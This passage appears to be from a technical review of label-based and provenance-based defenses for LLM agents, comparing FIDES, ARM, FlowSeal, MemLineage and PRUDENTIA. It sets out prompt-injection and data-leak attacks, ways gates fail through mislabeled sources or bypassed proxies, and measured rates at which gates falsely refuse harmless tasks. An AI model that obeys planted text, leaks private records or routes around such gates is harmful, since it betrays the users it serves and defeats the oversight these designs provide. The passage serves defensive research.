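Kolluri and colleagues call the gate's integrity policy *trusted action* and its confidentiality policy *permitted flow*. Neither implies the other:

| Policies in force | Attack that the gate stops | What can still happen |
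|---|---|---|
| Trusted action only | A note makes the agent send a bank statement to a stranger | The agent sends the statement to the wrong person without any attacker's influence |
| Permitted flow only | The statement reaches someone who may not read it | A note redirects the electricity payment to Birch Services |
| Both | Both of the above | A note distorts a summary, or the agent makes a permitted mistake |

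Costa and colleagues describe enforcing trusted action without permitted flow as a form of *robust declassification*. Private data may leave only when the decision to release it came from a trusted context, so they assume the release is intentional. This assumption can be wrong because, as they note, models misinterpret users and make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trusted.

### What can still go wrong when both gates hold

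Suppose the user asks only for a summary of the account, and the stranger's note falsely states that Birch Services has taken over Alder Energy's customers. A quarantined model includes the statement in the summary. The planning model makes the same calls it would have made without the note, and no private data reaches the stranger. Both policies hold, but the user now believes the false statement.

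The user may then type, "Pay the electricity bill to Birch Services." Costa and colleagues treat user messages as trusted, so in a fresh session the gate would allow the payment, even though the user's instruction came from the attacker's untrusted text.

Untrusted text can also prevent an action. If a note falsely claims that a bill is already paid, the agent may not make a payment call for the gate to check, even though an unpaid bill can matter as much as a misdirected payment.

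Kolluri and colleagues always permit calls without serious consequences, so label checks also don't limit how many of these an agent makes. An attacker could use such calls to raise operating costs, which Costa and colleagues list among an attacker's possible goals, for example by making the agent take extra turns or use expensive tools. A separate rule could limit the number of calls. The planning loop by Costa and colleagues could also record past actions in order and check rules about them, such as "pay each bill only once".

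A policy may also need to cover the data sent to the model. Costa and colleagues assume that attackers can't observe queries to the model, and they treat both these queries and the agent's replies to the user as harmless. But if the user doesn't want the company hosting the model to see a bank statement, checking only tool calls is too late, because a query may have already sent the statement to the company. Costa and colleagues note that the same loop could check every action the planner proposes, including queries.

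### Labels at the source

Every guarantee above assumes that data has the right label when it enters the system. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) presents a defense, ARM (Agentic Reference Monitor), that shows how much depends on this step. ARM is a proxy that sits between the agent and its tools and checks every call that passes through it. It records calls and results in a graph and gives each call the lowest trust level among the recorded data that led to it. By default, it denies a call if this level is below that of a trusted tool's output.

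ARM can label each field of a result separately. In one of Chinaei's examples, a contact record has a trusted name and an untrusted e-mail address. ARM blocks an e-mail to that address, although the same record's name would pass. The rule for a field is

trust(field) = the field's own label, if it has one; otherwise, the label of the whole record.

The person who connects the tool has to supply the separate labels. Without them, Chinaei writes, tracking by field adds no security beyond one label per object. In the bill example, a record of an incoming transfer contains a date, an amount and the sender's note. If the bank's tool has a trusted label and nobody labels the note separately, the note is trusted too, and the gate allows a payment to Birch Services. If the whole record is labeled untrusted, the gate also rejects payments that depend on the bank's own date or amount.

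In the label format that Costa and colleagues use, a label also covers everything below it in a structured result. In their AgentDojo tests, they labeled fields only one level deep, so a nested record had a single label.

Designers also disagree about which sources to trust. ARM ranks tool descriptions below every other source, because a malicious server can change them. Costa and colleagues treat them as trusted. If the basic planner adopted ARM's ranking, its context would be untrusted from the start, because the model receives the tool descriptions with every query.

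A system may also change a label after checking the data. Costa and colleagues mention that a system could run a document through a standard prompt injection detector and then mark it as trusted, but they warn that relying on such detectors could weaken the guarantee. An attack that fools the detector would pass every later check, even if the join and the gate worked perfectly.

Chinaei claims explicit secrecy for ARM, not full non-interference, because the model's reasoning is hidden from the monitor. Denials can also reveal information. ARM blocked the attack in all three scenarios built to test it, and a deliberately simple comparison system missed all three. These scenarios show that the graph can represent distinctions the simpler system can't, but they didn't include a live model or measure how often ARM blocks legitimate calls.

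### FlowSeal and its checker

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, study leaks that don't need planted instructions. An outsider talks to an agent that holds another person's private records and persuades it to disclose them in the course of ordinary work. In their main example, a woman wants her ex-husband's psychiatric diagnosis. The paper introduces three attacks:

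- She asks the agent to fill in its section of a shared document.
- She gives the agent a list of true and false entries and asks it to delete the false ones.
- She splits the exchange between two channels, so that an e-mail asks only for a one-word confirmation while a shared page asks for the details.

In the second attack, the agent writes nothing secret, but the entries it leaves in place reveal the diagnosis. This is an implicit flow, which explicit secrecy would permit.

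The researchers' defense, FlowSeal, uses a *taint set*, a list of identifiers of private records that may have influenced the agent's output. Somebody first has to register each record with its text, its owner and the people who may receive it, although software can infer some of this from contacts and access lists. An interceptor written in ordinary code then examines every call that writes or shares data:

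1. If the recipient is on the trusted list, the call runs. If the recipient is on the blocked list, the interceptor denies it.
2. For anyone else, the interceptor finds the records in the taint set that this person may not receive. If there are none, the call runs.
3. If there are any, a separate language model compares the full text of those records with the proposed output and answers "safe" or "blocked".

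FlowSeal puts all registered records in the taint set at the start, so a record is tainted even before the agent reads it. In effect, this is whole-context taint with a model deciding which outputs are harmless enough to declassify. The agent can't skip the check, and the checker doesn't see the conversation in which the attacker made the request look routine. But the proposed output may contain text the attacker supplied. Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their threat model, so their results don't show whether such text could mislead the checker.

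Under the theorem, nothing derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorized outsider unless the checker wrongly returns "safe". The code guarantees that the check runs, but the result can still be wrong.

The tests ran each of 105 scenarios three times. The next table gives the average share of private items that leaked. The comparison defense is a detailed prompt that instructs the agent to verify identities and wait for consent.

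| Attack | Prompt defense | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Deleting false entries | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Two channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

For the two-channel attack, the paper reports 43.8% for the prompt defense in its results table but 38.5% in its text. The reduction is large either way. In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion attack leaked 34.7% of the items under an existing defense that only advises the agent, and none under FlowSeal.

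Shim and colleagues also removed parts of FlowSeal and repeated the shared-document attack:

| Version | Items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Without the instructions to the agent | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| Without the interceptor | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Checker always answers "blocked" | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Checker always answers "safe" | 24.9% | 79.4% |

The second row weakens the claim that the agent's instructions aren't critical for security. The interceptor and checker were still running, but they let through many more leaks when the agent had no guidance, so the complete system's low leak rate depends partly on the agent's cooperation. The small leak with a checker that always blocks is unexplained. It could come from a route outside the checker or from errors by the model that judged the results.

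When the owner was willing to consent to disclosure, the agent delivered 32.7% of the requested items under FlowSeal, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% under the prompt-based defenses. This was mainly because the agent asked for consent less often under FlowSeal.

In one recorded failure, FlowSeal released a health detail because nobody had registered it as private, which left the checker with no record to compare it with. The theorem covers only data labeled as sensitive, so it did not apply to this detail.

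### Does FIDES leave enforcement to the model?

Shim and colleagues write that the model performs all of FIDES's policy enforcement, which would make FIDES vulnerable to their attacks. The algorithm that Costa and colleagues published contradicts this. When the planner proposes a tool call, the planning loop evaluates

if not policy(action), then abort; otherwise, run the tool.

Ordinary code evaluates the policy, which is a rule about labels. The model chooses which call to request and whether to inspect a variable, but it can't approve its own call. FlowSeal relies more on a model at this step, because its checker decides whether to release the output.

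FIDES might still fail against some of these attacks, depending on its labels and policies. If the label on the diagnosis excludes the ex-wife, a strict permitted-flow policy would stop the agent from writing the diagnosis in a document she can read. The more flexible policy from the AgentDojo tests also allows the call if the context is trusted. If the program presents her request as a message from the agent's own user, the request gets a trusted label by default and the agent could disclose the diagnosis. To stop the deletion attack, the policy would also have to treat deleting an entry from a shared page as a disclosure to everyone who can see the page.

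Shim and colleagues didn't test FIDES. They explain that it serves a different purpose and that they couldn't connect it to their benchmark. Their results show weaknesses in defenses that rely on prompts, but they don't show how well FIDES works.

### The conditions behind each guarantee

The guarantees of all the designs depend on correct labels at the source and a gate that the agent can't bypass. The designs differ in their other conditions, which the next table compares.

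| Design | Record of where data came from | Estimate of what influenced the output | Protection of stored labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-context taint | The program only needs to know what entered the context | None | Needed if data outlasts the context |
| Variables in FIDES and CaMeL | Ordinary code must carry labels through every operation | None | Needed for variables and stored data |
| Narrower label with a new model run | The program must know which texts it left in | A bad estimate mainly costs usefulness | Needed if data outlasts the context |
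| Narrower label on the original call | The program must know all the inputs | Must detect nearly all untrusted influence | Needed if data outlasts the context |
| MemLineage | Must include every untrusted parent | Needed when the system uses weights | Signatures and a log reveal changes |
| PACT | Must keep the full list of earlier sources | Must match each argument to its real source | Needed for source lists |
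| ARM | Must link each call to all the data behind it | None once the links are complete | The agent can't change the graph |
| FlowSeal | Every private record must be in the register | The checker must recognize text derived from a record | The agent must not be able to change the register |

Whole-context taint needs neither a separate record of parents within a session nor attribution, both of which are difficult to provide. It can do without them because the program assembles the context and treats everything in it as an influence. An attribution method that misses influenced calls, as NeuroTaint did for 6.5% of them on its own benchmark, can give some of those calls the wrong label. The join includes every correctly labeled text in the context.

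Designs that keep detailed records can fail when a link is missing. In ARM, a call with no recorded data behind it gets the highest trust level, that of the developer's own instructions. MemLineage treats an entry without a strong parent as trusted, and its proof that labels persist assumes that the record includes the right parents. If either system failed to record that a payment to Birch Services came from the note, the gate could allow the payment, which whole-context taint would deny.

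But if someone labels the note as trusted, whole-context taint allows the payment too. It also fails if the agent can reach the payment service without passing through the gate. Chinaei acknowledges that ARM's code can't prevent this by itself, because the people who deploy it have to route every call through the proxy. Otherwise, an agent that can run shell commands might contact the bank directly, and no label in any of these designs would stop the payment.

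*SPA* (2026), a paper on agents that keep data between requests, points out that systems with richer records of provenance and permission can express rules that a simple comparison of labels can't. But the guarantees of these richer systems depend on someone writing a correct and complete policy for each tool. PACT, for example, needs the right role for every argument. A single context label needs only a list of sensitive tools and the level of trust each requires, though mistakes in that list can also weaken its guarantees.

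Finally, both approaches require stored data to keep its label, so even whole-context taint has to save its label with any stored summary and prevent the agent from changing that label.

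## False denials and lost utility, measured

A gate can uphold its guarantee and still block payments that the user wanted. On AgentDojo, using one label for the whole context roughly halved the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed. But more precise tracking can remove only one of the two causes of false denials.

### Why a gate refuses harmless actions

To tell the causes apart, it helps to ask whether the agent would have made the same call without the untrusted text.

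In the electricity bill example, the payment to Alder Energy depends only on the trusted bill, although the stranger's note is also in the context. If the gate can establish that the recipient and amount came from the bill, it can allow a payment that a single context label would block.

Now suppose that Dana, the user's flatmate, e-mails a list of household jobs, and the user tells the agent, "Do everything on Dana's list." One item is to pay 80 euros to a plumber, Fern Repairs. The plumber's name appears nowhere else, so the untrusted e-mail determines the call, as the user wanted. Even perfect provenance tracking would label the recipient untrusted, and a gate that requires a trusted recipient would still deny the payment. An attacker who had broken into Dana's account could produce the same call with the same labels, so the user has to endorse the list or approve the payment.

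*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* mentions another case of this kind, in which an agent needs to follow external documentation. For example, an agent might install a program by following the instructions on the developer's website.

Some actions combine the two situations. If Dana's list says only "pay the electricity bill", the recipient and the amount still come from the trusted bill. Rules for individual arguments would allow the payment even though an untrusted e-mail triggered it, because they don't check what prompted the call. Anyone who can write to the list can decide when the agent pays a trusted bill.

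In many AgentDojo tasks, the user relies on untrusted text. Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of the 97 tasks as ones where the right sequence of calls depends on stored data. In others, the sequence is fixed but an untrusted file supplies a recipient or an amount. If the policy requires those values to be trusted, better tracking won't let the agent finish such tasks alone.

### MemLineage against coarser defenses

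Ouyang and Hou compared MemLineage, their system for labeling memory entries, with simpler defenses in a scripted test. The last column covers sensitive actions taken while both trusted and untrusted text were in the context.

| Defense | Attacks blocked | Harmless workflows kept | Mixed cases recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures and log only | 1 of 3 | 4 of 4 | Not reported |
| No recall from memory | 3 of 3 | 0 of 4 | Not reported |
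| One label for the whole context | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 13 |
| MemLineage with argument rules | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 9 of 13 |

In two of the four harmless workflows, the agent sends an e-mail based on trusted memory entries. In the other two, it answers a question from an external document or from a saved summary of one. All four need recall, so removing it stops them. A single context label allows all four because none combines untrusted text with a sensitive action. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge that this set favors coarse taint, which is why they added the 13 mixed cases involving payments, e-mails, file access and sending data to a web service.

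For payments, they describe four scenarios:

| Scenario | One context label | Argument rules |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes the payment details from a trusted bill, with an untrusted note nearby | Deny | Allow |
| The agent uses the attacker's recipient, but a trusted bill names the right one | Deny | Replace the recipient |
| The agent uses the attacker's recipient and amount, but a trusted bill gives the right ones | Deny | Replace both |
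| All the evidence for the payment is external | Deny | Deny |

The score of 0 of 13 therefore includes correct denials as well as false ones. When the agent proposed the attacker's recipient, the context-label gate was right to refuse the call. MemLineage also refused those values, then completed the user's task by substituting values from the bill. Among the payment scenarios, finer provenance removes a false denial only in the one with a note near the bill. Ouyang and Hou list individual verdicts only for payments, so it is unclear how many of the nine recovered actions were allowed and how many were corrected.

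They don't itemize the four actions that MemLineage failed to recover either. In the payment scenarios, the argument rules deny a call only when all the evidence is external. The four were probably calls of this kind, perhaps one for each kind of tool. The gate blocked the attacker's value in all 13 cases, but in these four it had no trusted value to use instead. If the user did want to rely on the external source, as with Dana's list, the remedy would be to ask the user. MemLineage has a setting for this, but the comparison didn't use it.

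The comparison shows clearly how the mechanisms differ, but it provides little evidence about everyday use. Ouyang and Hou built both the defense and the test, which runs without a language model. A gate that denies every sensitive call in a mixed context will score zero on any set of mixed cases, however large. The result doesn't measure how often such cases arise or how often a trusted value is available.

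The coarse defenses in the table are also simplified. They model only removing recall and tainting the whole context, not the full published systems, Memory Sandbox and RTW-A. RTW-A, for example, lets an agent regain its powers in a fresh context or act with approval, so a real deployment of it might recover some of the 13 actions.

As in the AgentDojo banking cases, MemLineage also had the advantage that the test specified in advance which sources were trusted.

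The gain in the last column comes from the argument rules, and the comparison includes no version with entry labels alone. PACT likewise denied many more harmless actions when its argument roles were removed. The result is therefore better evidence for checking arguments than for recording the lineage of memory entries.

### Other counts of blocked calls

The most useful figure would be the share of legitimate calls that a label-based gate denies in everyday work. The closest result is that PACT made no false denials in a week of use, but its designers ran that test themselves, with only 15 tools. Other measurements from 2026 are of slightly different quantities.

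*MCPHunt* (2026) tests whether agents carry marked values from one connected service to another. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a taint guard intervened 196 times across 387 combinations of task and environment, a count that includes any unjustified interventions. Earlier versions of the paper claimed that the guard fully preserved utility on some tasks and that this result came from replaying the guard over recorded runs. The paper now withdraws both claims. A search of the data and code found nothing that reproduced them, and the remaining evidence comes from live runs with one model.

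A denial changes what the agent does next, so a replay can count the calls that a gate would have blocked but can't show whether the agent would have found another way to finish the task.

*APPA* reports utility between 64.2% and 91%, with no successful attacks in 1,320 guarded runs. Like AgentDojo's utility score, this utility measure doesn't separate false denials from the model's own mistakes. In their simulation, Gregory and colleagues measured the avoidable spread of restrictive labels, which is only a proxy for denied calls. In layouts without direct links between agents, this spread grew as tasks lengthened from 4 calls to 20.

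The largest measurement of false denials on real work comes from a gate that doesn't use labels. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews the actions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user had authorized.

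The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the results of those calls, so text planted in a tool result can't reach it directly. However, if the agent uses a job number that the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the number came from a search or the agent made it up. A provenance record could show where the number came from.

Anthropic also explains why a low rate of false denials doesn't necessarily make many tasks fail. The agent receives the reason for the denial and can try a safer approach, so one mistake usually leads to a single retry. After three consecutive denials, or 20 in a session, the program asks the user. Retrying helps less when a gate uses a single context label, because once the context is untrusted, a reworded request for the same payment will fail for the same reason.

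### Approval requests and PRUDENTIA

If a user is available, the gate can ask for approval instead of denying a call. A false denial then costs an interruption rather than the task. In February 2026, Kolluri and colleagues at Microsoft proposed two measures of this cost:

- *HITL load* (for "human in the loop") is the number of interventions a person has to make, added up over all completed tasks. In the formula, these are the calls that fail the label check.
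- *TCR@k* (for "task completion rate") is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most k interventions.

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks. It completes three of them, with 0, 1 and 3 interventions, and fails the fourth after 7 calls that didn't pass the check. Its HITL load is 0 + 1 + 3 = 4. TCR@0 is 25%, TCR@1 is 50% and TCR@3 is 75%.

The 7 calls in the failed task don't count toward HITL load, because Kolluri and colleagues expect a user to stop an agent that is making no progress. In their tests, most failed runs included repeated attempts at forbidden calls. A real user would have seen some of those requests, so HITL load understates the number of interruptions. It can also be low just because an agent completes few tasks.

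Kolluri and colleagues object to how earlier studies calculated the utility lost to label checks. Those studies compared a gated agent that received no help with an undefended agent that could make any call. In practice, many products require the undefended agent to ask before every consequential action. The next table uses an agent with that requirement as the baseline. Each cell gives the share of AgentDojo tasks completed without any approval, followed by the HITL load in brackets.

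| Model | Asks before every consequential call | One context label | FIDES | PRUDENTIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% (59.4) | 38.4% (39.4) | 50.3% (7.8) | 42.5% (23.8) |
| o3-mini | 24.3% (48.2) | 35.5% (32.4) | 50.1% (18.8) | 59.1% (16.4) |
| o4-mini | 32.8% (48.6) | 42.5% (34.6) | 53.2% (36.8) | 59.4% (19.2) |
| GPT-5 | 35.1% (52.0) | 43.4% (40.4) | 57.1% (41.3) | 72.7% (7.3) |

PRUDENTIA, the planner in the last column, keeps FIDES's label checks but also tells the model each tool's policy in the tool descriptions and lets it ask the user to endorse untrusted text. The model keeps track of the context's label. Before it reveals a hidden variable, it has to call a planning tool, explain why it needs the text and list the calls it intends to make afterwards. It can then ask for endorsement, which keeps the context trusted, or reveal the text without endorsement and accept the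 untrusted label.

PRUDENTIA addresses both causes of false denials. Planning helps the agent avoid reading untrusted text that it doesn't need. On data-independent tasks, where one sequence of calls works whatever the data contains, PRUDENTIA completed up to 25% more tasks than FIDES without human approval. Endorsement helps when the user wants the agent to follow untrusted text. On data-dependent tasks, PRUDENTIA reduced the human-in-the-loop (HITL) load by a factor of up to 2.5.

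In one recorded run, the user asks for a summary of the day's appointments and a link to reset a TechServices password. The model's plan needs no restricted tools after reading hidden text, so the model doesn't ask for endorsement. It finds two e-mails about the password, one from a TechServices address and one from an AOL address, with the text of both hidden. It reveals only the TechServices e-mail and reports the link. An agent that always asked for endorsement would have interrupted the user unnecessarily.

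The benefit depends heavily on the model. With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA completed 15.6 percentage points more tasks than FIDES without approval, and its HITL load was 7.3, against 41.3 for FIDES. It completed 79.5% of tasks with at most one approval per task and 80.0% with no limit. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA completed more tasks than FIDES overall (61.4% against 56.3%), but it completed fewer without approval and needed three times as many approvals. The paper's introduction claims gains over FIDES of up to 9% in tasks and a factor of 1.9 in approvals. These figures are for the two smaller reasoning models and exclude the much better result with GPT-5 and the worse one with GPT-4o.

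Finer labels don't necessarily mean fewer questions for the user. With o4-mini and GPT-5, FIDES completed more tasks without human help than the planner with one context label, but its human-in-the-loop (HITL) load was slightly higher. Kolluri and colleagues report that label checks reduced approvals by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6, compared with asking every time. That range fits o3-mini, but with o4-mini and GPT-5 the factor was only 1.3 to 1.4 for both planners.

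All the planners with label checks used the policies of Costa and colleagues, so the comparison between them is fair. If the policy also required a trusted recipient, FIDES and PRUDENTIA would probably request approval more often.

PRUDENTIA also costs more to run. With GPT-4o, its estimated average cost ranged from 3.9 to 6.3 US cents across the four environments, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 cents for the planner with one context label. Much of the increase comes from longer instructions and extra planning turns, which the researchers did not try to optimize.

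### Browser tasks that need no approval

On WASP, the benchmark with simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, PRUDENTIA needed no approvals. The agent that asks before every consequential action needed an average of 1.0 to 3.7 per task, depending on the model and the site. Planted text diverted that agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, but never diverted PRUDENTIA.

PRUDENTIA also completed more of the users' tasks than the undefended agent in seven of the eight combinations of model and site, and the same number in the eighth. With o3-mini on Reddit, the rate rose from 25.0% to 58.3%. Every case contained an attack, and the planted instructions often confused the undefended agent. Hiding them made the user's task easier, so a defense against injection doesn't always reduce utility.

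Neither of WASP's two user tasks, commenting and upvoting, requires the agent to read what other users have written. The planner can find the right button while that text stays hidden, so no call fails the label check. Kolluri and colleagues say that FIDES achieved similar results, but give no figures. The zero approvals therefore come mainly from hiding the text, and the test doesn't cover tasks like Dana's list.

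### How carefully people check requests

PRUDENTIA's security on AgentDojo depends partly on the user. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people approve harmless calls and stop harmful ones, but evidence from programming agents suggests that people often approve harmful calls too.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. A better test gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and, once per session, replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

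Anthropic used these results to justify making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. The requests were for terminal commands, and a payment to an unfamiliar company may be easier to recognize as wrong than those were. Even so, designers of a gate that relies on user approval can't assume the user will catch most attacks.

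Fewer requests should help. With GPT-5 on AgentDojo, the agent that always asks made about 0.74 requests per completed task, while PRUDENTIA made about 0.09. At those rates, a user would see the fiftieth request after about 67 completed tasks with the first agent and about 530 with PRUDENTIA. But the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so reducing requests doesn't make each decision reliable.

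Too many approval requests can also lead users to turn the checks off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about terminal commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and files. User review contributed to 105, including 80 in which the user had allowed actions to run without approval. Because these are reported cases, they don't measure how often automatic approval causes harm, but they show that false denials can eventually weaken security.

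The content of an approval request matters too. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in existing products show only a raw command on a single line. A gate with provenance could show more useful information, such as that the name on a payment to Birch Services came from a stranger's note, while the trusted bill lists Alder Energy. Kolluri and colleagues suggest using labels this way but leave the design for later work. They also warn that an attacker could try to manipulate what a request shows.

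Users welcome some interruptions. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), an experiment with 48 people, confirmations at intermediate steps reduced task time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them. Confirming part of a long task can prevent the agent from building on an early mistake. A confirmation request caused by an overly broad label doesn't help in this way if the user had no reason to review that step.

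The scope of each approval involves a similar trade-off. *APPA* proves that once a call fails a check on trust or permitted readers, reading more data can't make it pass. One remedy is an approval that applies only to the exact call shown and leaves the context's label unchanged. If Dana's list contained ten payments, the user would have to give ten approvals instead of one endorsement, but no approval would cover an instruction the user had overlooked.

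Anthropic reports that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented but only 3% of individual requests. People may examine a larger proposal more carefully, though users may often have rejected plans because they disliked the approach rather than because they noticed a danger. For Dana's list, the gate could show all ten recipients and amounts together and request one approval that covers only those ten payments.
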